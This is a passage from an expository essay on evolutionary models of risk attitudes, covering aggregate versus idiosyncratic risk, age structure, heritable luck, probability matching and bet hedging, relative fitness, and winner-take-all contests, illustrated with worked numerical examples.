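Here pₐ is the probability of surviving to age a, μₐ is the birth rate at that age, and λ is the population's growth rate. The factor e^(−λa) discounts later births, because in a growing population a child born later is a smaller share of its generation. The solution is the growth rate at which a newborn's expected future births, after this discounting, add up to one.

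In the simplest example, women have no children before age M and a constant birth rate μ afterwards. Leaving deaths aside, the equation reduces to μ = λe^(λM). If M is zero, growth equals the birth rate, and aggregate risk to the birth rate has no effect on growth, as in Robatto and Szentes's model. If M is positive, growth rises less than proportionally with the birth rate, so aggregate risk lowers growth. This is because a higher birth rate also raises the share of children too young to reproduce, which offsets some of the gain.

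Robson and Samuelson use a delay of M = 15 years and a birth rate of 0.1 daughters a year, roughly the rate in poorer modern societies. The growth rate is then 4.8 percent a year before deaths, and selection favours a relative risk aversion of 0.66 towards aggregate risk in the birth rate. If the birth rate is instead 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half, in long spells, growth averages about 4.6 percent, the same as for a steady birth rate of 0.091. Idiosyncratic risk with the same average would leave growth at 4.8 percent. As the delay increases, relative risk aversion approaches 1, the value for the logarithmic rule in the model with separate generations.

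### Risk at different ages

Robson and Samuelson also studied shocks that affect births at a single age. They found that small, rare aggregate shocks raise long-run growth if they strike below a certain age and lower it if they strike above. Faster population growth makes young people a larger share of the population and old people a smaller one. Extra births at a young age speed up growth and so increase the share of people who benefit, which means good spells add more than equally bad spells take away. Extra births at an old age reduce the share who benefit, so the effect is reversed.

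If birth and death rates are the same at all ages, the dividing line is the average age of the population. Robson and Samuelson then assume that any extra income goes into having children, so the same pattern holds for income. They predict that young adults will be willing to take aggregate risks with their income, such as investing in the stock market, and will withdraw from them as they get older.

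This prediction is weakened by its assumption of constant birth rates, which implies that infants can reproduce. Robson and Samuelson's general formula puts the dividing line at half the average age of mothers at childbirth, plus the variance of that age divided by twice the average. For women who have 0.1 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45, the average age is about 27 and the line falls at about 15, when childbearing starts. Aggregate risk to births would then be harmful at almost every childbearing age. If women kept having children at the same rate with no upper age limit, the line would be at about 24. Robson and Samuelson also cite a study by John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes, which found that households do not gradually reduce the share of stocks in their portfolios as they age.

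Whether aggregate mortality risk raises or lowers long-run growth again depends on whether it applies to rates or factors. Small, rare aggregate shocks to the death rate at any one age raise growth. But in a two-age example, Robson and Samuelson found that aggregate risk to the probability of survival lowers it. Each further increase in the death rate reduces survival by less, so a variable death rate gives a higher average chance of survival than a steady one with the same mean. For example, a death rate that is 0 half of the time and 2 the other half gives an average yearly survival of 57 percent, while a steady death rate of 1 gives 37 percent. This difference is enough to make variation in the death rate advantageous. If a shock changes the death rate equally at all ages, the risk is neutral, because growth falls by exactly as much as the death rate rises.

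Aggregate risk to survival can also affect how patient people are. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, working paper 2008, journal version 2009) starts from the standard result that selection favours discounting future births at the population's growth rate plus the mortality rate. Estimates of people's discount rates run as high as 12 to 20 percent a year, but yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers is about 1 to 4 percent, and the population barely grew over most of human history. If good and bad years change survival equally at all ages, they lower long-run growth without changing the trade-off between having a child now and having one later. People would then discount at the mortality rate plus the higher growth rate that the average environment would allow. For example, if a population grew by 2 percent a year between crashes that kept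 its long-run growth near zero, its members would discount at 2 percent plus mortality. This closes only part of the gap. With 2 percent mortality, a discount rate of 12 percent would require the average environment to support growth of 10 percent a year, far beyond what human populations achieve.

### Fertility thresholds

In the models above, births respond smoothly to resources. Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, instead assume that returns to consumption first increase and then decrease. In the simplest case, this is because a person needs a minimum amount to have any children. They find that selection can then favour arbitrarily strong aversion to aggregate risks with even a very small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome.

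A simple example with separate generations shows how this can happen. Suppose each parent leaves three offspring for every unit of food above a minimum of one. Everyone normally has 2 units of food and leaves 3 offspring, but in one generation in a hundred everyone has only 1.001 units and leaves 0.003 offspring. The type typically grows by a factor of 2.80 per generation. If instead one individual in a hundred separately had the same bad luck in every generation, the type would grow by a factor of 2.97. Without the threshold, halving the food would only halve the offspring, and the shared bad generation would reduce the growth factor from 3 to 2.98. With the threshold, as the bad generation's food falls towards one unit, the logarithm of its growth factor falls without limit, so a bad enough generation can outweigh any fixed improvement in the other 99.

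The threshold harms a type much less if the risk is idiosyncratic, because the type's other members go on reproducing. Some economists explain loss aversion with a different kind of threshold, which concerns a single individual's chance of survival.

### Luck that passes from parent to child

In all of these models, a child's luck is independent of its parent's. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, drop this assumption. They call a risk heritable if reproductive success is correlated between parents and children but not between two people picked at random. Their main example is a foraging technique that children copy from their parents. A family that finds a good technique by chance keeps its advantage until somebody changes technique, and its share of the population grows in the meantime.

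The running lottery shows how much this matters. Over five generations, a type that takes the lottery grows as follows:

| How luck works | Descendants per founder after five generations |
|---|---|
| One draw per generation for the whole type | about 88 (typical) |
| Sure 3 offspring, for comparison | 243 |
| A new draw for each individual | 525 |
| Each family keeps its founder's draw | 3,889 |

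In the last case, after five generations, half of the founders have one descendant each and the other half have 6⁵ = 7,776 each, an average of about 3,889. Almost all members of the type then belong to the lucky families, so the type grows by a factor of almost 6 per generation.

Luck that lasts only some generations also has this effect. If each child has an even chance of keeping its parent's luck or drawing again, the type eventually grows by a factor of 4.60 per generation. If only one child in ten draws again, the factor is 5.70.

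Heller and Robson use continuous time, where aggregate and idiosyncratic risk lead to the same growth, so that any advantage must come from inheritance. In one of their examples, a person has a 10 percent chance of a yearly birth rate of 5 percent and otherwise has no children. Nobody dies, and newborns inherit their parent's birth rate. If the risk is aggregate or idiosyncratic, the population grows at the average rate, 0.5 percent a year. Under heritable risk, growth depends on how long people keep their birth rate before they draw a new one:

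| Average time between draws | Growth per year | Share of people with the high birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.6% | 13% |
| 20 years | 1.6% | 32% |
| 100 years | 4.1% | 82% |

Heller and Robson prove that the growth rate is always above the average birth rate. They also prove that it is at least the highest possible birth rate minus the yearly chance of a new draw, however unlikely that highest rate is. A rare but lasting stroke of luck can therefore raise growth a great deal.

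From this, Heller and Robson derive a taste for positively skewed gambles, which offer a small chance of a very large prize. Suppose a person's yearly birth rate, in percent, is the square root of their food supply, and they can have either 1 unit for certain or a 1 percent chance of 100 units. Both options provide 1 unit on average. The sure option gives a growth rate of 1 percent a year, and the gamble gives only 0.1 percent if the risk is idiosyncratic. But if families keep the outcome for 20 years on average, the gamble gives 5.1 percent. The same person should still refuse most fair gambles, because diminishing returns outweigh the benefit unless the prize is large enough. Heller and Robson suggest that this could be why generally cautious people also buy state lottery tickets.

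Heller and Robson's explanation for why people prefer skewed gambles is plausible, but so is the one from probability weighting in prospect theory. Theirs would be more convincing if people preferred these gambles mainly when the prize would last and could pass to their children, but ordinary lottery sales do not show this. Their model also assumes asexual reproduction, though they expect a similar but weaker effect if a child inherits the relevant gene from only one of its two parents.

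A more serious limit is that heritable luck can turn into aggregate risk. In Heller and Robson's example, each family either quadruples or dies out every period, with equal chance. After ten periods, about one family in 1,024 survives, with more than a million members, and the population has grown 1,024-fold. With infinitely many families, this growth continues forever even though each family eventually dies out, but a population with any finite number of families eventually dies out.

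Heller and Robson tested how much this matters in simulations of 3,000 people spread over 300 families. Members of a family shared a yearly birth rate of either 0 or 2 percent, and everyone had a death rate of 1.4 percent. Each year, a person had a 2 percent chance of getting a new draw of the birth rate, either because the whole family drew again or because the person moved to another family. The theory for infinite populations predicts growth of 0.014 percent a year, while fully shared luck would make the population shrink by 0.4 percent a year. When moving was only 1 or 5 percent as common as family-wide draws, a couple of successful families came to contain most of the population. A single bad draw then affected almost everybody, and the population died out in the runs the paper describes in detail. When moving was a quarter as common as family-wide draws, no family held more than about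 10 percent of the population, and growth was close to the theoretical prediction.

### Whether the models contradict each other

Heller and Robson's arithmetic helps to reconcile Robson's original model with Robatto and Szentes's, which gives a different answer because it describes a different gamble. Suppose that a family keeps its birth rate for a fixed period, after which each member draws a new rate. If the possible rates are 0 and 1.79 per generation, as in the running example, a founder has on average 3,889 descendants after five generations when the period is five generations, and 525 when it is one. As the period shrinks towards zero, the number falls towards 88, the same as when the whole type shares its luck. The ordinary idiosyncratic lottery over 1 or 6 offspring is therefore equivalent to a gamble over rates that a family keeps for one generation.

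Robson and Samuelson's results on age differ in a similar way from an online appendix in which Robatto and Szentes argue that aggregate risk is neutral for any age structure. Robson and Samuelson show, in a simple case, that both approaches give the same growth rate but average income differently. Robson and Samuelson compare a risky income at a given age with its plain average, while Robatto and Szentes use an average that also accounts for how many people are that age in good times and bad. If shocks strike the young, more people receive the income in good times, so this second average is higher than the plain one, and the risky income does only as well as the higher average.

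### Which assumptions fit ancestral humans

Food shortages probably changed how fast people had children, so it makes sense to model them in terms of rates. Robson and Samuelson note that underfed rats have far fewer young, though evidence on people is scarce. Because humans take fifteen years or more to have their first child, such risks would not have been neutral. But the estimate of 0.66 for relative risk aversion applies only if good and bad conditions last long enough for the population's age structure to adjust, which takes decades.

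Most bad seasons are much shorter than a generation, and women spread their births over many years. An approximation from Robson and Samuelson's work on impatience, applied to independent one-year shocks to everyone's births, implies a relative risk aversion of about one divided by the length of a generation in years, or roughly 0.04 for a generation of 27 years. Ancestral humans would therefore have had little evolutionary reason to fear a shared dry year more than a private shortage of the same size, as long as the dry year affected only births. They would have had more reason to fear a shared shock than a private one if it was a drought that lasted a generation or an epidemic that killed much of a community within weeks. Such an epidemic is the kind of disaster in Robatto and Szentes's model.

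Inherited luck also seems likely, since children learn from their parents and often live where their parents did. Heller and Robson argue that this must have made heritable risk common. But neighbours also copy each other's techniques and hunt the same herds, so families in one band would have shared much of their luck. The advantage of heritable risk depends on having many families whose luck is independent, and enough movement between them to keep one family from becoming most of the population. A gamble with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success is also a poor prospect for a small group, because if fifty founders each take it once, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them wins.

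## Why a mixture of choices can beat any single choice under shared risk

So far, we have assumed that all members of a type make the same choice. Under aggregate risk, a type can grow faster if its members choose differently, because conditions that are bad for one choice may be good for the other. Selection can then favour individuals that often pick the option with the worse odds.

### Probability matching

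In the 2011 model of Brennan and Lo, each individual chooses once in its life between two actions, a and b. Everyone who picks the same action leaves the same number of offspring, so the risk is purely aggregate. An individual picks a with probability f and its offspring inherit that probability, so every value of f from 0 to 1 defines a type. In a large type, a fraction f of the members picks a. If a yields A offspring in a given generation and b yields B, the type multiplies by fA + (1 − f)B, and its long-run growth rate is

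E[ ln( fA + (1 − f)B ) ]

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, illustrate the model with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny season, the valley has shade and water, and nests on the plateau fail. In a rainy season, the valley floods and only the plateau nests survive. Suppose that three seasons in four are sunny, and that a nest in the right place yields 2 offspring and one in the wrong place yields none. A type that nests in the valley with probability f then multiplies by 2f in a sunny season and 2(1 − f) in a rainy one, so its long-run growth rate is

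ln 2 + 0.75 ln f + 0.25 ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), so f = 0.75. The fastest-growing type puts 75 percent of its nests in the valley, which equals the probability of a sunny season. This is called probability matching. The type multiplies by 1.5 in sunny seasons and by 0.5 in rainy ones, for a long-run growth factor of about 1.14 per generation. A type that chooses each site half the time always has half its nests in the right place, so its population stays constant. A type that always nests in the valley doubles every sunny season but dies out in the first rainy one, so it has about a 6 percent chance of lasting ten generations.

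Matching is a form of bet hedging, which means accepting a lower average fitness in exchange for less variation between generations. A matching individual has 1.25 offspring on average, compared with 1.5 for one that always nests in the valley. Small departures from matching barely reduce growth, since types that choose the valley 70 or 80 percent of the time grow by a factor of about 1.13 per generation. Selection would therefore be slow to remove types that only roughly match. Larger errors towards the likelier site reduce growth much more, and a type that chooses the valley 95 percent of the time shrinks by about 9 percent per generation.

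The number of offspring per successful nest doesn't affect the best mixture, because it multiplies every type's growth equally. But if a successful nest yielded fewer than about 1.75 offspring, even the matching type would shrink.

Brennan and Lo also simulated this example, with 3 offspring per successful nest and ten founders for each of five types. The type that always nested in the valley had almost 16 million members after 13 generations and none after 14. The matching type had 174 million after 25 generations, which was lucky, since its typical size by then would be between 6 and 7 million. The sizes of the types can't be compared directly, because the types evidently did not have the same weather. In the seventh generation, for example, the always-valley type tripled while a type that chose the valley nine times in ten lost 70 percent of its members. The extinction of the always-valley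 type is the more reliable result, because a single rainy season is enough to cause it.

The same mixture solves Kelly's betting problem. On an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.75, the Kelly rule is to stake half of one's wealth, which multiplies that wealth by either 1.5 or 0.5. A gambler who bets everything, three quarters on the likely outcome and a quarter on the other, ends with the same amounts. The nesting animals have no equivalent of unbet money, so the type hedges by having members nest at both sites.

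William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described such behaviour in 1982 as "adaptive coin-flipping", and Brennan and Lo present their result as a generalisation of this idea. In *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, Cooper (2013) compared the mathematics to that of spreading money across investments. Cohen's seeds are another such mixture.

### When exact matching fails

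Exact matching is best only when a nest in the wrong place yields no offspring. If it still yields c offspring, a single bad season can no longer wipe out the type that always nests in the valley, so hedging helps less. The best share of valley nests is then (1.5 − 0.25c)/(2 − c), capped at 1. The table gives the typical growth factors of the best mixture, exact matching and always choosing the valley.

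| Offspring of a nest in the wrong place | Best share in the valley | Growth, best mixture | Growth, exact matching | Growth, always valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.14 | 1.14 | extinct |
| 0.25 | 82% | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.68 | 1.61 | 1.68 |

The best mixture leaves three times as many offspring in a sunny season as in a rainy one, matching the three-to-one odds of sun. When c is 2/3 or more, a type that always chooses the valley already leaves at most three times as many offspring in sun as in rain, so mixing would only lower its average. Even at c = 0.5, choosing the valley exactly three-quarters of the time, to match the odds of sun, does worse than always choosing it.

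Brennan and Lo give a general test for when a mixture is best. If every member of a type chooses b, switching a few to a speeds up the type's growth when the ratio A/B averages more than 1 over the possible states. Likewise, if every member chooses a, switching a few to b speeds up growth when B/A averages more than 1. A mixture is best when both averages are above 1. If a wrongly placed nest yields 1 offspring, A/B averages 1.63 but B/A averages only 0.88, so the type grows fastest when every member nests in the valley.

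The yields affect which mixture grows fastest only through the ratio of the two actions' yields within each state. Suppose a plateau nest yielded 20 offspring in rainy seasons instead of 2, and all other yields stayed the same. Plateau nesters would then average 5 offspring and valley nesters 1.5, so an individual maximizing its own expected offspring would always choose the plateau. A type that always did so would die out in the first sunny season. The fastest-growing type would still put three quarters of its nests in the valley, because the tenfold increase raises the growth of every mixture by the same factor in rainy seasons.

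Exact matching can also be best when both actions always yield something, but only for certain combinations of yields. For example, at odds of three to one, it is best if a yields four times as much as b in the likelier state and a tenth as much in the other. Reasonable Deviations' *Probability matching and Kelly betting* (2022) describes a related model in which exact matching is never optimal. With a probability of 0.75 and a reproductive factor of 5, the best fraction is 0.7.

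The theory therefore predicts mixing under fairly broad conditions and exact matching only in special cases. This makes it easier to test, because changing the payoff for a wrong choice should change behaviour. *To maximize or randomize?* used this prediction in an experiment with odds of 70 to 30. People received 2 for a right guess and either 0 or 1 for a wrong one. The model favours matching when a wrong guess earns 0 and always guessing the likelier outcome when it earns 1.

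### Why individual luck removes the motive to mix

Suppose instead that each nest has its own weather, independent of the others, with a 75 percent chance of sun. A type that nests in the valley with probability f then has a growth factor of 2 × [0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)], or 0.5 + f. This is highest when f is 1, so the always-valley type grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and the matching type by 1.25. After twenty generations, the ratio of the always-valley type to the matching type is about 38 times its starting value. Random choice gives no benefit here because the separate weather at each nest already spreads the type's risk.

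Enough independent luck can also remove the advantage of mixing. Suppose the whole region has the same weather, but each nest has an independent one in ten chance of facing the opposite conditions, perhaps because of its exact position. By Robson's criterion, the best share of valley nests rises from 75 to 81 percent. If that chance is one in four, the best share is 100 percent, so mixing no longer helps, even though every nest still depends heavily on the region's weather.

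Animals and people often face such mixed risks, so the simple model probably overstates how widely selection would have favoured matching. Selection might still have favoured matching for choices with extreme shared consequences, such as where to breed on a flood plain.

### Differences in attitude instead of random choice

A type with many members can achieve the right mixture even if no individual chooses at random. Three quarters of its members could always nest in the valley and the rest always on the plateau, provided that the type passes on the rule that produces this split, so that each generation's young divide in the same proportions whatever their parents did. If the young copied their parents' sites instead, the valley family lines would die out in the first rainy season and the plateau lines in the first sunny one.

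Heller and Nehama apply this idea to attitudes to risk. They note that random choice is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, in which a mixture of two options never has higher utility than the better option. In their model, each individual has a fixed attitude to aggregate risk and chooses accordingly, but attitudes differ between individuals with the same genes. Everyone is risk neutral about idiosyncratic risk.

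In the running example, suppose that a share α of the population takes the aggregate lottery over 1 or 6 offspring and everyone else takes the sure 3. The population multiplies by 3 − 2α in a bad generation and by 3 + 3α in a good one. Its long-run growth is highest when α is 0.25, which makes these factors 2.5 and 3.75. The typical growth factor is then √(2.5 × 3.75), or 3.06, compared with 3 if nobody gambles and 2.45 if everybody does. The gain over the sure option is about 2 percent per generation, which compounds to a factor of 7.7 over a hundred generations.

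A few gamblers help because they raise the population's average in proportion to their number, while the harm from variation grows roughly with the square of their number. Heller and Nehama prove that nobody should gamble if the sure option yields at least the lottery's arithmetic mean, that everybody should gamble if it yields no more than the harmonic mean (1 divided by the average of the reciprocals), and that a mixture is best in between. For the running lottery, the arithmetic mean is 3.5. The reciprocals of its outcomes, 1 and 1/6, average 7/12, so the harmonic mean is 12/7, or about 1.71.

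To produce the right share for every sure option, the members' certainty equivalents must fill the whole range between the two means. The least risk-averse member is risk neutral and values the lottery at 3.5. The most risk-averse has a relative risk aversion of 2 and values it at 1.71. A member with logarithmic utility is only moderately cautious in this population.

The exact distribution is complicated, and individuals with the attitudes it requires would sometimes violate the independence axiom. However, Heller and Nehama found that a much simpler distribution, with relative risk aversion spread evenly between 0 and 2, does almost as well. To show how close it comes for the running lottery, the last column gives the share of such a population that would prefer the lottery to the sure option.

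| Sure option | Growth if everyone takes it | Best share of gamblers | Growth at the best share | Gamblers if attitudes are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 3.06 | 24% |
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 50% | 2.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 2.50 | 76% |

If everyone gambles, growth is 2.45 in all three cases. The mixture helps most when the sure option also yields 2.45. Growth is then the same whether everyone gambles or everyone takes the sure option, but an even split raises it by 10 percent.

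Heller and Nehama tested an even spread of risk attitudes in a simulation of 10.7 million generations, each with a new sure option and a new lottery. A population with logarithmic utility lost 2.1 percent of the highest possible growth, a risk-neutral one lost 7.7 percent, and one with the even spread lost only 0.14 percent. Thirty other ways of drawing the gambles gave similar results. Heller and Nehama suggest that the remaining gain would be too small to justify the mental effort of a more complicated rule, though they don't formally model that effort.

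One weakness is that each generation faces only one risky option. If there were several foraging techniques, each with its own shared luck, the population would also have to divide its gamblers among them. Heller and Nehama note that equal shares are best if the techniques have identical odds and independent luck, but they leave the general problem open. A type that always gambles grows by a factor of 2.45 per generation if there is one lottery over 1 or 6 offspring, and by 2.93 if its members split evenly between two independent ones. With three, it grows by 3.13, which beats the 3 from the safe option. As the number of independent lotteries rises, growth approaches 3.5, the value under idiosyncratic risk.

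Heller and Nehama cite life insurance data in which about 80 percent of people have a relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. This fits their prediction but supports it only weakly, because the data concern money and attitudes could vary for many other reasons. Their theory also implies, more specifically, that differences in risk aversion between individuals should not be genetic. If children always inherited their parents' attitudes, selection would act on each attitude separately. In a population that repeatedly chose between a sure 3 and the shared lottery, the gamblers' family lines would grow more slowly and become rare, and the population would lose the benefit of the mixture.

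### Whether mixing is altruism or group selection

An animal that nests on the plateau expects only 0.5 offspring, against 1.5 for one that nests in the valley, but its choice doesn't give other animals more offspring, because individuals in the model don't interact. According to Brennan and Lo, however, Cooper and Kaplan saw adaptive coin-flipping as a form of altruism, since individuals seem to give up some of their own fitness for the good of the population.

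The apparent sacrifice also disappears if one counts relative fitness instead of offspring. Suppose that almost the whole population matches. In a sunny season, the average animal leaves 1.5 offspring and a valley nester leaves 2, so the valley nester's relative fitness is 1.33. Three quarters of seasons are sunny, so valley nesters average 1. In a rainy season, the average animal leaves 0.5 offspring and a plateau nester leaves 2, so the plateau nester's relative fitness is 4. A quarter of seasons are rainy, so plateau nesters also average 1. If 90 percent of the population nested in the valley, valley nesters would average 0.83 and plateau nesters 2.5.

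Heller and Nehama credit John McNamara with showing in 1995 that individuals who maximise their relative fitness produce the best mixture. They doubt that ancestral individuals could have done this deliberately, since they would have had to know what everyone else was doing. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (Grafen, 1999) treats the geometric mean principle as a description of what a population maximises. Relative fitness connects that principle to the individual, because a choice can lower an animal's expected number of offspring without lowering its expected share of the next generation.

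Zhang and colleagues extend the argument about shared risk to group selection, in which some groups of organisms outlast or outgrow others because of differences between the groups. Biologists have long disputed how important group selection is. In the Zhang model, reproduction depends on two environmental factors that affect everybody, such as an island's weather and terrain. Individuals inherit their abilities at farming and mining, which determine how much each activity depends on each factor. They also inherit a probability of choosing to farm. All individuals with the same abilities count as a group, even if they never meet.

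In the numerical example, the fastest-growing types all depend equally on weather and terrain. Some achieve this balance by always farming and others by always mining. The rest depend too heavily on one factor when they farm and on the other when they mine, so they have to mix the two activities to balance them. After many generations, an observer would see farmers, miners and people who do both, and might conclude that selection had favoured whole groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a separate theory of group selection is not strictly necessary to explain altruism and cooperation, though they think correlated risk may deserve its own name.

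They are right that correlated luck can mislead an observer. In three seasons out of four, always-valley animals have more offspring on average than matching ones, yet the matching type lasts. Someone who studied a few sunny seasons might well think that an advantage to the group had outweighed a disadvantage to individuals. But selection in the model favours only an inherited rule, and Zhang and colleagues themselves state that it does not occur at the level of the group.

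The claim about altruism and cooperation is much less convincing. Altruism requires one individual to give up some of its own reproductive success to help another, and cooperation requires individuals to affect each other's success. In this model, an individual's number of offspring depends only on its own choice and abilities and on the environment. The model can explain why relatives behave differently, but not why one would feed or defend another.

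Brennan and Lo describe a second way selection could seem to act on groups. If some regions have mainly idiosyncratic risk and others mainly aggregate risk, populations in the first kind of region grow faster, as if individuals had sought out safer places. With the nesting odds, the best type grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation where each nest has its own weather and 1.14 where all nests share it, which makes about a 16-fold difference after ten generations. This advantage comes from the place, so it would favour an inherited trait only if that trait made its carriers more likely to settle or stay in such regions.

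## Models of competition for rank and the taste for gambling

In the nesting example, plateau nesters expect fewer offspring than valley nesters but the same share of the next generation. Okasha traces to John McNamara, Alan Grafen and Philip Curry the general point that individuals of the fastest-growing type can be described as maximising expected relative fitness. Success can also depend on rank, as when the strongest few males father most of the young. Maximising expected relative fitness agrees with the logarithmic criterion, but competition for rank can favour gambles that are unfavourable under that criterion.

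### From the logarithm to relative fitness

Suppose that members of the fastest-growing type leave r*(s) offspring on average in state s of the environment. Let a small fraction ε of them switch to another choice, which yields r(s). Since the slope of ln x is 1/x, the logarithm of the type's growth factor changes by about ε × [r(s)/r*(s) − 1]. The type already grows as fast as possible, so this change can't be positive when averaged over the states. It follows that

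Σₛ πₛ r(s)/r*(s) ≤ 1

If the type makes up almost the whole population, r*(s) is the population average, and the left-hand side is the expected relative fitness of an individual that makes the other choice. Members of the type have an average relative fitness of exactly 1, so no individual can do better by choosing differently. Dividing by the population average has the same effect as the logarithm because the logarithm's slope at that average is one divided by it.

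In the running example, the best mixture has a quarter of the population taking the shared lottery. The population then averages 2.5 offspring in a bad generation and 3.75 in a good one. A gambler's relative fitness is 0.4 in a bad generation and 1.6 in a good one, while a safe individual's is 1.2 and 0.8, so both average 1.

The rule can mislead if the population has a different mixture. If everyone else takes the sure 3, a gambler's relative fitness is 1/3 or 2, an average of 1.17, so the rule favours gambling. But a type that always gambles would typically shrink by about 18 percent per generation relative to the rest, because the geometric mean of 1/3 and 2 is 0.82. The average of 1.17 means that a few more individuals should gamble. It falls to 1 as the share of gamblers rises to a quarter, so individuals who follow the rule need to respond to what others do.

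McNamara found an equivalent description in which individuals maximise expected offspring but use distorted probabilities. Each state's weight is its true probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. With the best mixture in the running example, the bad generation gets a weight of 60 percent instead of 50. The lottery is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 offspring, the same as the sure option.

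### Whether the rule is rational

Okasha compares McNamara's weights to the decision weights in theories that depart from expected utility. He also sees a parallel with the economist Maurice Allais's objection that expected utility theory fails to distinguish a dislike of risk from diminishing returns to money. The philosopher Bengt Hansson illustrated the objection with a professional gambler who prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none. The gambler chooses the single copy because extra copies are useless, not out of fear of risk. Evolutionary models distinguish these two causes of caution, as in the example of the foraging animal.

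Others have used evolution to support expected utility theory, and Okasha includes a 2007 paper by H. A. Orr among these attempts. Robson showed that selection can violate the theory, while Curry argued that it need not. Okasha attributes this apparent contradiction to the different ways they describe the outcomes. Robson counts an individual's own offspring, which makes a private and a shared lottery over 1 or 6 offspring the same gamble, so no utility function can rank one above the other. Curry counts offspring relative to the population average. With the best mixture in the running example, the shared lottery yields 0.4 or 1.6 with equal chances, while a private one yields 0.4, 2.4, 0.27 or 1.6 with equal chances. These are different gambles, with averages of 1 and 1.17, and an individual whose utility is its relative fitness ranks them correctly.

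Curry's argument restores expected utility, but Okasha notes that people can often make a seemingly irrational choice look rational by describing its outcomes in more detail. The fact that some description satisfies the axioms is therefore weak evidence of rationality. Like Heller and Nehama, he also doubts that individuals could keep track of their relative fitness. Selection may produce nothing better than creatures that care about food, sex and their own offspring, and he would expect such creatures to violate expected utility theory. He leaves open whether their violations would match those found in experiments.

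None of this shows that people should follow an evolved rule. A rule becomes common because its carriers left more descendants, and a person may not want to maximise descendants. Someone who takes a private lottery over 1 or 5 instead of a shared one over 1 or 6 gets a worse lottery, and the past success of other people who chose the same way doesn't make up for that. The choice makes sense if they care about their share of the next generation, but then that concern is their reason for it, and evolution can explain why they have the concern without showing that they ought to have it.

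### Ten candidates for one place

Suppose ten candidates compete for a single place, which goes to the highest scorer, and ties are broken at random. Nine of them independently draw a score of 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the tenth takes a sure 3, they win only if all nine rivals draw a 1, which has a probability of 1 in 512, or about 0.2 percent. If the tenth takes the lottery too, their chance of winning is 10 percent.

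The number of places determines whether gambling pays:

| Places for ten candidates | Chance of a place with a sure 3 | Chance with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 9% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 91% | 70% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 90% |

With nine places, a candidate only has to avoid coming last, and the cautious candidate almost certainly does. The same pattern holds if the nine rivals all take the sure 3. A lone gambler then gets a place half the time, which is better than the chance from taking the sure 3 if there are fewer than five places and worse if there are more. The sizes of the scores don't matter as long as 3 lies between the other two, so the lottery's higher mean has no effect. A lottery over 1 or 3.01 would give the same chances.

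*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) studies how risk attitudes evolve when winner-take-all contests decide who reproduces. In its main model, a very large population splits into random groups of equal size in each generation. The member with the highest draw leaves as many offspring as the group has members, and the others leave none. A lottery spreads if the chance that one of its takers wins exceeds their share of the group, whatever that share is. The lottery that gives 1 or 6 with equal probability meets this condition against a sure 3 in any group of three or more, but not in a pair, where each option wins half the time.

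Small groups can favour caution. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a sure 1 with a gamble that has the same mean, paying 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In a pair, the sure option wins two times in three. It also spreads in groups of three, but the gamble spreads in groups of five or more, because somebody usually draws the 2.5. They prove that in large enough groups, the lottery with the better chance of the highest scores always spreads. The group may have to be very large, however, since a 1 percent chance of scoring 7, and otherwise nothing, would displace the lottery over 1 or 6 only in groups of about 645 or more.

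In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, several attitudes to risk can also persist in the population. They add a third option, which gives 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. In pairs, the third option beats the sure 1, the sure 1 beats the gamble on 2.5, and that gamble beats the third option, as in rock, paper, scissors. All three can then coexist in fixed proportions, with three sevenths of the population taking each gamble and one seventh taking the sure option.

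If the entire population competes in a single contest, selection can fail to remove a plainly worse option. Dekel and Scotchmer compare an even chance of 1 or 2 with an even chance of 0 or 2. In a large population, the winner almost always scores 2, so the difference between 1 and 0 hardly ever matters. Rare mutations then switch the population back and forth between the two options. A lottery reliably takes over only if its highest possible score exceeds its rival's, as a 6 exceeds a sure 3.

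It is uncertain how far these models apply to people. Dekel and Scotchmer cite a study of elephant seals in which only about 9 percent of the males ever bred. They say that extending the argument to human males would require that such animals' behaviour is comparable to human risk-taking, that genes influence it, and that humans inherited those genes from ancestors who competed in this way. They describe the evidence they found as indirect at best.

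### Mates, status and wealth

Contests for mates can have more than one winner. Dekel and Scotchmer report that Paul Rubin and Chris Paul argued in 1979 that males may take risks if females accept only those with incomes above a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a man with 8 has no chance of a mate, but an even bet of 4 gives him a mate half the time. A man with 12 is already above the threshold, so the same bet can only hurt his chances. The argument would fit young men well, because they have had less time to accumulate wealth and are more likely to be below the threshold, but it predicts that they become cautious as soon as they pass the threshold.

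Robson's *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996) links lottery tickets to relative wealth. In its model, a man's number of offspring depends on his wealth relative to other men, because richer men can attract several partners. According to Dekel and Scotchmer, men in this model choose very risky lotteries if they choose any at all. Much as in the ten-candidate example, this is because a man who wins a little passes few rivals and gains few partners.

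Rank can also encourage gambling if people value it for its own sake. Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, assumed that everyone has the same utility function, which depends on wealth w and on the fraction F(w) of people who are poorer. In the simplest case, utility is

V(w) = u(w) + αF(w)

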